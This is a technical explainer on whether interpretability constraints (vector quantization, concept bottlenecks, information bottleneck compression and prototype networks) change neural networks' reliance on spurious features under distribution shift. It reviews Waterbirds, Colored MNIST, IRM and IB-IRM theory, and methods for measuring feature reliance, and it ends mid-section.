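# How Discrete Codes, Concept Bottlenecks, Compression and Prototypes Change Generalization Under Distribution Shift

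## The four constraints and how reliance on a feature is tested

Discrete codes, concept bottlenecks, compression and prototypes each restrict what a neural network passes from its input to its prediction. A network normally makes its prediction from an internal representation, a long list of numbers that usually means little to a person. Discrete codes replace this representation with an entry from a finite list of vectors, concept bottlenecks with a set of named concepts, and prototypes with a set of similarities to stored examples. Compression limits the representation to a small number of bits. These restrictions can make the network easier to interpret, but they can also change which properties of the input it uses, and therefore how accurate it is when the data change.

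The Waterbirds dataset shows why the second effect matters. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual method, which minimizes average training error. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

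In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained three networks on images of birds, varying how often the background matched the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when bird and background were unrelated, 73.8% when 95% of the training birds had a matching background, and 38.4% when all of them did. All three networks scored about 94% when the test birds were placed on plain gray, so they could classify the birds without the background. Each class score was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, and the background score was large enough to override the bird score.

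A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the model's accuracy on the shifted data. The bird's shape is a stable feature because its relation to the label stays the same after the shift. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not after the shift. Researchers call a spurious feature a shortcut when it is easy to learn and the model uses it. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its prediction changes when someone alters the feature or breaks its link to the label.

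A bottleneck is a layer between the image and the label that limits what information can pass. It might remove the landscape. It might equally keep the landscape and discard the bird, because the landscape predicts the label nearly as well in training and may take less capacity to encode. The landscape might also pass through in a form that a person can recognize, such as a stored patch of lake. This helps people check the network but does not improve its accuracy on a duck in a field.

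The constraint may also fail to restrict what the model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes SoLU, an activation function meant to make each neuron of a language model stand for one concept. SoLU reduced the values of the less active neurons, but a later normalization layer could amplify them again, with the mixed concepts still in them.

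### Vector quantization

Vector quantization swaps each internal vector for the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built it into a trainable network, the VQ-VAE, which compresses an input and then reconstructs it. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a vector $z_e(x)$. The codebook holds $K$ vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, and the layer outputs

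$$z_q(x)=e_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x)-e_j\rVert_2 .$$

Picking the nearest entry has no usable gradient, because a small change in $z_e(x)$ usually leaves $k$ where it was. The straight-through estimator gets around this by copying the gradient from the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as if the quantizer were absent. The codebook itself then receives no gradient from the reconstruction, so the loss has two further terms:

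$$L=-\log p(x\mid z_q(x))+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)]-e\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert z_e(x)-\mathrm{sg}[e]\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here sg marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second moves codebook vectors towards the encoder's outputs, and the third, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook.

Tightness depends on the size of the codebook and on how many codes describe one input. A code from a codebook of 512 carries at most 9 bits. Van den Oord and colleagues described a 128-by-128 color image with a 32-by-32 grid of such codes, which reduced the number of bits by a factor of about 43. The size of the grid matters more than the size of the codebook, because halving the grid's sides removes three quarters of the bits, while doubling the codebook would add only one bit per position. In an extreme case, the same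 researchers compressed a frame from a 3D game environment into three codes, or 27 bits. The reconstructions kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but the decoder filled in its own textures.

The readable part of the representation is a short list of integer codes. The codes have no names, but a person can guess what one stands for by looking at the images that share it. The VQ-VAE loss contains no label, so the codes store whatever helps reconstruct the image. In a bird photograph, the landscape often covers more pixels than the bird.

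### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) bases its predictions on named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the network into $g$, which maps the input $x$ to a list of predicted concepts $\hat c$, and $f$, which maps those concepts alone to the label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. The concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, for photographs of 200 bird species, and ten clinical findings, including bone spurs, for grading arthritis in knee x-rays.

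The two halves can learn in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts and $g$ from the images, and they meet only at test time. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

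where $L_Y$ measures error on the label and $L_{C_j}$ error on concept $j$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts; as it grows without limit the model approaches the sequential version.

A person can read and correct every concept score. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value at test time is called an intervention, and on the x-rays two such corrections cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale of 0 to 3. But a unit matches its named concept only to the extent that training enforces the match. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the x-rays, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error because the units no longer matched their named concepts. Such a layer can allow leakage, which is information about the label that passes through the concept layer without belonging to any named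 concept.

So the concept set and $\lambda$ together determine how tight this bottleneck is. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) call a concept set complete when the concepts carry at least as much information about the label as the input does, $I(X;Y)\le I(C;Y)$. Completeness concerns accuracy and does not make the concepts stable. Koh and colleagues warn against expecting robustness from an arbitrary concept set. A set that includes "stands in front of water" lets the background shortcut in Waterbirds pass through the bottleneck.

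### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck (IB) limits how much passes and leaves the form open. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For an input $X$, a label $Y$ and a representation $Z$, training maximizes

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X),$$

so that $Z$ keeps what bears on the label and forgets the rest of the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this to deep networks and described the ideal $Z$ as a minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest summary of the input that loses nothing about the label. They put $\beta$ on the other term, minimizing $I(Z;X)-\beta I(Z;Y)$, so in their notation a larger $\beta$ means less compression. Both conventions are in use, and a sentence such as "robustness rose with $\beta$" can mean opposite things in two papers.

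Neither quantity is easy to compute for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds, writing the objective in the first form above. Their encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian cloud $p(z\mid x)$ and draws a random point $z$ from it, a decoder $q(y\mid z)$ predicts the label from that point, and training minimizes

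$$\frac1N\sum_{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid x_n)\,\Vert\,r(z)\big]\Big).$$

The first part is ordinary prediction error. The second measures how far each input's cloud is from a fixed reference cloud $r(z)$. Because the reference is the same for every input, a cloud close to it adds only a small penalty but carries little information about its input.

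On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best setting gave an error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for the plain network. The good settings let through roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. Past $\beta\approx 10^{-2}$ the error rose sharply, by which point fewer than $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits got through, too few to distinguish ten digits.

Compression is the least interpretable of the four constraints. It gives a count of bits and, when $Z$ is two-dimensional, a map of where each image lands, but no concepts or parts. Both terms of its objective are defined on the training distribution, so a landscape that predicts the label there counts as relevant information.

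### Prototype networks

A prototype network scores an input by its similarity to learned reference examples. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*. Its convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, turn a bird photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one per patch. Each prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length, and its score is that of the best-matching patch:

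$$s_j(x)=\max_{\tilde z\,\in\,\mathrm{patches}}\log\frac{\lVert\tilde z-p_j\rVert_2^2+1}{\lVert\tilde z-p_j\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}.$$

A prototype's score is high when some patch of the image lies close to it. A single linear layer then adds up the scores to classify the image. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

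Two extra losses shape the space in which these distances are measured. The clustering loss is the average squared distance from each training image's closest patch to the nearest prototype of its own class, and training reduces it. The separation loss is the negative of the same average computed for the nearest prototype of any other class, so training increases that distance. Ordinary classifiers already tend to gather each class into one tight cluster, which is known as neural collapse, so it is hard to predict how much the clustering loss adds. After this stage, training moves each prototype onto the nearest real patch from its class and then refits the last layer.

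*This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people consider prototype models readable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Only the first two follow from the design. Moving a prototype onto a training patch ties it to a real piece of an image, but that piece may well show only background, such as sky. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that Chen and colleagues saw some prototypes settle on the background and added a pruning step to remove them.

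How tightly prototypes constrain a model depends on how many there are and whether classes share them. ProtoPNet gives each class ten prototypes of its own, or 2,000 for 200 bird species, while the later ProtoPool lets classes share them. Prototypes restrict the form of the evidence much more than the amount, because even a smaller set produces real-valued scores, which can carry much more information than a 27-bit code.

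### Four kinds of shift

"Robust to distribution shift" can describe four quite different achievements.

In a broken correlation, the spurious feature stops predicting the label or starts predicting the opposite. Waterbirds tests for this with images that look ordinary.

Corrupted or restyled images keep their label and content but look different because they are noisy, blurred, or drawn instead of photographed. The stable feature is still in the image, and the difficulty is detecting it.

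A new combination pairs familiar parts in a way absent from training, such as a known shape in a color it never had. Real benchmarks can mix this shift with a broken correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained on data in which every bird matched its background, so a waterbird on land at test time was a new combination and also broke the correlation between bird and background.

When an input belongs to a new class, none of the model's labels is correct. The model can usefully either detect that the input is unlike the training data, which is called OOD detection, or learn the class from a few examples. A model can be good at detection without being good at classification, and vice versa.

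The same mechanism can help under one kind of shift and hurt under another. A codebook that maps a slightly noisy vector to its usual entry removes the noise, which should help with mild corruption. But it also encodes an animal of an unknown species as a string of familiar codes, which should make it harder to notice that the animal is new.

### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the standard planted shortcut. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. Each label is then flipped with probability 0.25, so a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. Next, each digit is colored red or green to match its final label, but the color is swapped for 20% of digits in one training set, 10% in a second, and 90% in the test set. Each set is an environment, a body of data with its own relation between the spurious feature and the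 label.

Color therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training. A model that used only color would score about 85% across the two training environments and 10% at test. ERM came close to this, with 87.4% and 17.1%. A network given grayscale digits scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. The paper's own training method, which is designed to find a predictor that works equally well in every environment, scored 70.8% and 66.9%.

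With balanced labels, color carries about 0.39 bits of information about the label in the pooled training data, and the digit's class carries about 0.19. If compression left room for only one binary feature, and the choice were based only on the training data, the better choice would therefore be color.

One weakness of Colored MNIST as a test of constraints is that color is the spurious feature by construction, so any method that discards color will do well, even if it has no tendency to favor stable features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a flipped version in which color is stable and the digit is not. A constraint that passes the original and fails the flipped version favors shape over color, regardless of which is stable. Colored MNIST is still used despite this weakness, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning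 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both it and Waterbirds.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest test breaks the correlation between a feature and the label, then measures the remaining accuracy, usually in the worst group. But low accuracy can also result from having few training examples of that group. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but some of its errors on similar test images may have occurred because it had seen so few. The gray backgrounds largely rule out this explanation for Waterbirds, because the network classifies the same birds easily once the landscape is removed.

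Editing the input can test reliance on a feature even when nobody has planted a shortcut in the data. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one kind of information at a time in photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but 28% when they cut the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on local shape. This contradicted the common view that CNNs are biased towards texture, which was based on images combining the outline of one object with the texture of another. Such images show which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, which may not be the cue it depends on for ordinary recognition.

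Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, found a flaw in the argument. Accuracy can fall after an edit because the network relied on what the edit removed, or because the edit removed a great deal. To separate these causes, they measured the damage independently of any network, using handcrafted image features. For each edit they computed $J$, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, and defined the damage as $1-J_{\text{edited}}/J_{\text{clean}}$. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blurring than to shape distortion, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture after all. However, the researchers had also replaced the shuffled pieces with a smoother distortion, which may explain part of the reversal.

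This problem is more serious when ranking different features within one network than when comparing a constrained network with an unconstrained one. In that comparison, both networks receive the same edited images, so the damage is equal, and a difference in the share of accuracy they keep comes from the networks rather than the edits.

Interventions change values inside the network. In a concept model, an expert sets a concept's score to its maximum if the concept is present and to its minimum if it is absent. If the label prediction does not change, the network did not rely on that concept for that input. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes only the model, not the world. Even if swelling accompanied arthritis without causing it, correcting the "swelling" unit would still improve the diagnosis. An intervention can therefore reveal reliance on a feature without showing whether the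 feature is stable. For networks without named concepts, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy part of the representation from one input into the processing of another and check whether the output changes accordingly.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's frozen features to find out what information they contain. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images that stacked an easy picture (a handwritten 0 or 1) above a harder one (such as a coat or a dress), with both always agreeing with the label. On test images where the two halves disagreed, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a simple probe on the same features recovered the coat or dress with high accuracy, so the network had encoded the stable feature but did not use it in its predictions.

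It is also a mistake to conclude that the landscape affects the label because a probe finds it in a constrained network. A powerful probe can even learn the task itself, so careful studies also train it on random labels and report the difference in accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers have interpreted good probe performance in several ways, some of which the method supports better than others. More recent work such as *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats probe accuracy as a measure of available information and makes no claim about use.

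One repair is amnesic probing, which removes what the probe found. If $w$ is the direction along which the probe separates its two classes, the edited representation is

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

If removing information from a network lowers its performance, the network was probably using that information, provided the removal left everything else intact. Unchanged performance is weaker evidence that the network wasn't using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

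### What a fair comparison needs

Studies that add a constraint usually change other things too. To show that the constraint itself changed the model's reliance on a feature, a study should change only the constraint and keep the backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), labels, number of parameters and pretraining the same.

Labels are the easiest to overlook. A concept bottleneck model is trained on concept annotations that a standard network doesn't get. Koh and colleagues controlled for this with a network that learns to predict the same concepts as a side task but has no bottleneck. On ordinary bird photographs, it misclassified 16.2% of images, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and 19.9% for the jointly trained bottleneck model. The extra labels reduced errors and the bottleneck increased them, which a comparison of only the standard network and the bottleneck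 model would not have shown.

Training details can change accuracy by more than any plausible effect of a constraint. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network got 60.0% in the worst Waterbirds group with default settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped training early, while average accuracy stayed between 93% and 98%. Burgert and colleagues found that a modern training recipe raised the accuracy a ResNet-50 keeps under shuffling from 28% to 62%, without changing the architecture. Backbones and pretraining also matter. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a roughly linear relation between a model's ordinary accuracy and its worst-group accuracy after its last layer has been refitted on balanced data, so a constrained model with a stronger backbone is likely to look more robust for that reason alone.

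Comparisons between models also need to account for how the last layer was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only that layer, on a small set of images where the background did not predict the bird, and matched or beat specialized methods. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that models retrained this way remain susceptible to spurious correlations, so refitting only partly solves the problem. The benefit is still large enough to affect a comparison in which a prototype network refits its last layer and the baseline does not.

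Some constraints are easy to remove for a control. Alemi and colleagues trained their model with $\beta$ set to zero, which removes the penalty and leaves the network the same. Van den Oord and colleagues compared their discrete codes with continuous ones using the same encoder and decoder. The effect of ProtoPNet's constraint is harder to isolate because the model adds layers, two losses, a step that moves prototypes onto training patches, and a special training schedule all at once. A study would have to remove these one by one.

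Many methods for spurious correlations are tuned by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so the tuning already uses information about the shift. If $\lambda$, $\beta$ or the codebook size is chosen this way for one method in a comparison, the other method should be tuned on the same images.

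## What proofs say about compression and spurious features

On Colored MNIST, a one-bit representation would do best in training by keeping the color, which is the spurious feature. On other data, the same limit removes the spurious feature. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proved when compression removes spurious features and gave examples where it does the opposite.

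### Environments and the invariance constraint

Ahuja and colleagues use training data from several environments. They want a predictor whose error stays low even in the worst environment that could occur, which may be absent from training. No method can achieve this without some limit on the possible environments, because every label could be reversed in a new one. They therefore assume that one fixed rule links the stable features to the label in every environment, while the spurious features may change.

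Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method from the 2019 paper that introduced Colored MNIST, uses the differences between environments to look for that rule. It splits a network into a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a classifier $w$ that uses them, and solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R^e(\tilde w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every training environment } e,$$

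where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. The constraint accepts only features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment. If a feature's relation to the label varies, the best classifier varies with it, and the feature fails the test.

How much this helps depends on whether the stable features are fully or partly informative about the label. They are fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known, and partly informative otherwise. In the original Colored MNIST, they are partly informative. Some labels are randomly flipped and the color is based on the result, so the color carries information about the flips that the digit lacks. A later variant has ten classes and no flips, and its colors are based on the digit itself. There the digit is fully informative, and the color is a noisy copy of the same information.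 Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labeled datasets resemble the variant because annotators look at the object, except perhaps when it is so blurred that they have to guess from the background.

### Two features, then three

The simplest fully informative case has one stable bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance and equals the label, and one spurious bit, which agrees with it 90% of the time. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

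$$w_{\text{st}}x_{\text{st}}+w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12(w_{\text{st}}+w_{\text{sp}}).$$

Every choice with $w_{\text{st}}>|w_{\text{sp}}|$ classifies all the training data correctly. For example, a stable weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0.9 put the threshold at 0.95. If only the stable bit is 1, the score is 1 and the classifier correctly predicts 1; if only the spurious bit is 1, the score is 0.9 and it correctly predicts 0. But if the spurious feature reaches 2 after the shift, like a background greener than any in training, an input with a stable bit of 0 scores 1.8 and is misclassified as 1. Neither ERM nor IRM excludes this classifier, because it makes no errors in any training environment, and adding environments of the same kind does not change that.

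Compression does exclude the spurious bit. When a representation is a fixed function of the input, the information it keeps about the input equals its entropy, $I(X;\Phi(X))=H(\Phi(X))$. A representation that keeps both the stable and spurious bits has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, with 1 for the stable bit and 0.47 for whether the spurious bit agrees with it. Either one alone has an entropy of 1 bit, but the spurious bit gives the wrong label 10% of the time, while the stable bit is always right. The lowest-entropy representation with zero error is therefore the stable bit alone. This result depends on the 10% of disagreements. If the two bits always agreed in training, each would have an entropy of 1 bit and predict perfectly, so minimizing entropy would not select one over the other.

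The counterexample has two stable bits and one spurious bit. The label is the XOR of the stable bits (1 when they differ), flipped at random with probability $q$. The spurious bit copies the final label with an error rate that varies between environments. With the rates from Colored MNIST, $q$ is 0.25 and the spurious bit is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Keeping both stable bits takes 2 bits and gives 25% error, while keeping only the spurious bit takes 1 bit and gives 15% error on average. A network could compute the XOR first and pass on only the result, which would also take 1 bit, but the spurious bit would still be more accurate. A classifier that copies the spurious bit fails if that bit's error rate rises to 90% at test.

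The invariance constraint fixes this. The stable bits predict the label with 75% accuracy in both environments, so the same classifier is best in both. The spurious bit is 90% accurate in one environment and 80% accurate in the other, so no single classifier that uses it can assign the right confidence in both. The fix requires a loss that scores probabilities, because if the loss only counted errors, copying the spurious bit would be the best rule in both environments and would satisfy the constraint.

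Some problems need both the invariance constraint and compression. Ahuja and colleagues describe a label that is a noisy copy of one stable bit, together with two spurious bits. The first spurious bit copies the label with an error rate that varies between environments, and the second copies the stable bit with a fixed error rate. At the same rates as before, when the stable bit and the first spurious bit are both 0, the label is 1 with probability 3.6% in one environment and 7.7% in the other, so the invariance constraint excludes the first spurious bit. It cannot exclude the second, whose error rate is the same in every training environment, but compression removes that bit because it adds entropy without adding accuracy. The researchers call ERM with an entropy penalty IB-ERM, and IRM with the same penalty IB-IRM.

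### What the theorems require

The theorems extend these examples to linear models. The input is an invertible linear mixture of stable and spurious features. In classification, the label depends on which side of a linear boundary the stable features fall, and it may be randomly flipped. The support of a feature is the set of values it can take.

Theorem 2 shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every environment that follows the model if the stable features stay within a bounded region in training and leave a gap between the two classes. Tilting the true boundary slightly inside the gap leaves every training label unchanged, so the training data fit both boundaries equally well, but the two boundaries classify some points farther out differently. For classification, Ahuja and colleagues therefore add support overlap, the assumption that stable features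 at test take only values that also occurred in training. Linear regression doesn't need this assumption, since the 2019 paper had already shown that IRM succeeds there without it, given enough sufficiently different environments.

Under that assumption, Theorem 3 shows that ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of stable and spurious values at test also occurred in training, however much the frequencies have changed. This holds even if the classifier gives weight to the spurious feature. Both methods fail if the spurious feature can take new values, because they still allow classifiers like the one with weights 1 and 0.9.

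Under Theorem 3, a correlation that breaks at test time does no harm if training contains every combination of label and spurious feature and the classifier is correct on the whole training distribution. ERM did poorly on Waterbirds even though the training images include all four combinations of bird type and background. This does not contradict the theorem, because fitting a few unusual images does not ensure that a classifier is correct on the whole distribution.

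Theorem 4 says when compression helps. In its first half, the stable features are fully informative, and the spurious features are a linear function of them plus independent noise with mean zero, $Z_{\text{sp}}=AZ_{\text{st}}+W$. IB-ERM and IB-IRM then succeed whatever values the spurious features take at test, while ERM and IRM fail. The proof rewrites the output of any linear predictor as

$$\Phi_{\text{st}}\cdot Z_{\text{st}}+\Phi_{\text{sp}}\cdot Z_{\text{sp}}=(\Phi_{\text{st}}+\Phi_{\text{sp}}A)\cdot Z_{\text{st}}+\Phi_{\text{sp}}\cdot W$$

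and then drops the last term. The training predictions stay correct, because the predictor was right whichever way the noise pushed the output. The entropy falls, because adding independent noise had raised it. A predictor that uses the spurious features therefore never has the lowest entropy.

The second half covers linear regression with partly informative stable features. In this setting, IRM and IB-IRM succeed if there are more than twice as many environments as input dimensions, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. Only IB-IRM succeeds in both halves, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when the kind of data is unknown.

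Theorem 5 compares how quickly ERM and IB-ERM reduce the spurious weight in the two-bit example. Gradient descent on the ordinary loss (ERM) eventually makes this weight negligible relative to the stable weight, but very slowly. At 90% agreement and a penalty strength of 0.58, by the time IB-ERM brings the ratio of spurious to stable weight below 0.001, ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09. Compression can therefore matter even where ordinary training would eventually find the right classifier.

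### The original tests

Entropy is hard to minimize directly, so the experiments used

$$\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big).$$

The middle term, IRMv1, approximates the invariance constraint. It is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in any environment. The last term penalizes variance, which limits entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with the same variance. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives IB-ERM.

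The first tests used linear models on synthetic data. In Example 2, animal features fully determine whether the label is cow or camel, and the background agrees with the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time in three training environments. ERM had a test error of 0.42 and IRM 0.45, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM both reached 0.00. In Example 3, the stable features are only partly informative, and the spurious features separate the classes along a different direction in each environment. With three environments, all four methods had errors of 0.48 or 0.49, about the same as guessing. A model trained without the spurious correlation had an error of 0.01.

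With six environments, IB-IRM, the recommended method, did worse than Theorem 4 suggests. In Example 2, its error was 0.43, compared with 0.02 for IB-ERM. In Example 3, IRM had the lowest error at 0.14, followed by IB-IRM (0.19), IB-ERM (0.26) and ERM (0.33), though standard deviations of nearly 0.2 make this order uncertain. The theorem describes the exact optimum of IB-IRM, which training with two competing penalties may not reach.

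Ahuja and colleagues also tested neural networks on images. Accuracy on the shifted data, in percent, was as follows:

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, color follows the digit | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO on colored backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

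The first row is good evidence that the penalty helps when a correlation breaks, because IB-ERM and ERM used the same network and data, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength without test-like images. Still, compression closed only about 30% of the gap between ERM and a network trained on digits with unrelated colors, which reached 99.0%.

The original Colored MNIST gives much weaker support. The researchers tuned the penalties on images from the test distribution. When they tuned only on images like the training ones, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. IB-ERM's 50.2% is about what random guessing would score with two classes, so the penalty may have removed the color without getting the network to use the digit.

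Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, and the test images came from a location absent from training. The gain from 49.8% to 56.4% is an average over only three runs at one location, and ERM's standard deviation was 4.4 points. The COCO experiment placed objects on colored backgrounds, with entirely new colors in the test images. Theorem 3 predicts that ERM fails in this case, so the 9-point gain over four runs, achieved without tuning the penalty, is the closest match between the theory and the image results. Accuracy was still low, at 31.7% for ten classes.

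The penalty could have produced these gains by keeping outputs small, rather than by reducing how much information passed through the network. Halving every output lowers its variance without discarding any information.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compared the calibration of IB-IRM with that of other approximations of IRM. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. IB-IRM's calibration error varied least between environments, which suggests that its predictions depended less on environment-specific features. But Yoshida and Naganuma also note that no approximation of IRM has generally beaten well-tuned ERM in OOD accuracy.

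### When the spurious feature is simpler

The first half of Theorem 4 depends on the spurious features being a noisier version of the stable ones. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows what can happen when they are not.

In the first failure case, the stable feature is the spurious feature plus noise, and the label is the sign of the stable feature. In training, the spurious feature is always −2 in one environment and always 2 in the other, while the noise is −1 or 1. The stable feature is therefore −3 or −1 in the first environment and 1 or 3 in the second. The spurious feature's sign always matches the label in training, and its entropy within each environment is zero, compared with 1 bit for the stable feature. IRM and IB-IRM both allow a classifier that uses only the spurious feature. At test, the spurious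 feature is 1 and the noise is −2 or 2, so the label is negative half the time. The classifier always predicts positive, so its error is 0.5.

In the second failure, the label determines the spurious feature. The stable feature is −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and encoding it takes 2.58 bits. The spurious feature is −1 or 1 in one environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. Encoding it takes 1 bit. The test environment reverses the sign, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

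In both failures, the entropy measured is that of a linear feature. A deep network could reduce the stable feature to its sign before the bottleneck, and the stable feature would then have no more entropy than the spurious one. Compression would then favor neither feature, which is less harmful than favoring the spurious one but still gives no protection.

Deng and Jia prove in their general theorem that all four methods fail if the spurious features separate the classes perfectly across the training environments and have lower entropy than the stable features in each environment. Perfect separation is likely when there are many spurious dimensions and few environments, which they consider common for images.

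In synthetic tests, the penalty both helped and hurt. With three environments in which animal and background always agreed, IB-ERM cut the error from 0.45 to 0.22. In another dataset, the stable features separated the classes by a much wider margin, but the spurious features had lower entropy. Adding the penalty to ERM there raised the error from 0.18 to 0.50. The first result needs careful interpretation because the animal features have the same distribution as the background features at a hundredth of the scale. Shrinking a continuous variable lowers its entropy as these methods measure it, so the animal features had lower measured entropy without containing less information.

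Deng and Jia's remedy, CSIB, uses a person's labels to detect spurious features. It first runs IB-ERM and finds which directions of the input the model uses. It then makes two copies of a training example, pushing those directions to opposite extremes and leaving everything else unchanged. If a person gives both copies the same label, the model was using spurious features, so CSIB deletes those directions and starts again. Deng and Jia proved that this works for linear classification under all three kinds of spurious correlation they studied. When the stable features are a noisy version of the spurious ones, the proof also requires the spurious features to separate the training classes. CSIB needs only one environment. It also needs a weaker condition than support overlap, namely that every linear classifier that is best on the stable features in training is also best at test.

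On a synthetic dataset where the stable features were a noisy version of the spurious ones, CSIB had an error of 0.00 with three environments, against 0.50 for IB-ERM. On the original Colored MNIST, CSIB reached 60.0% accuracy, against 43.8% for IB-IRM and 9.9% for both ERM and IB-ERM. But CSIB gets information about which features are stable from the labels for the edited examples, and the other methods don't have this information. Ahuja and colleagues also reported 50.2% for IB-ERM, not 9.9%, with the same rates of flipping and coloring, so the result for compression alone seems to depend heavily on training details.

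### Minimal summaries of incomplete data

Ideally, compression produces a minimal sufficient statistic. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a paper on OOD detection, expresses the sufficiency of a representation $z$ as $I(x;y\mid z)=0$, which means that the input $x$ adds no information about the label $y$ once $z$ is known.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a perfect summary of the training data is still a good summary after a shift. It uses an ideal distribution in which every label occurs equally often with every value of the spurious factors, so that, for example, cows and camels are equally common on every background. The minimal sufficient statistic on this distribution, $T_{\text{ideal}}$, defines the robust features. A learned representation $T'$ contains spurious features if $T_{\text{ideal}}$ does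 not determine it, that is, if $H_{\text{ideal}}(T'\mid T_{\text{ideal}})>0$.

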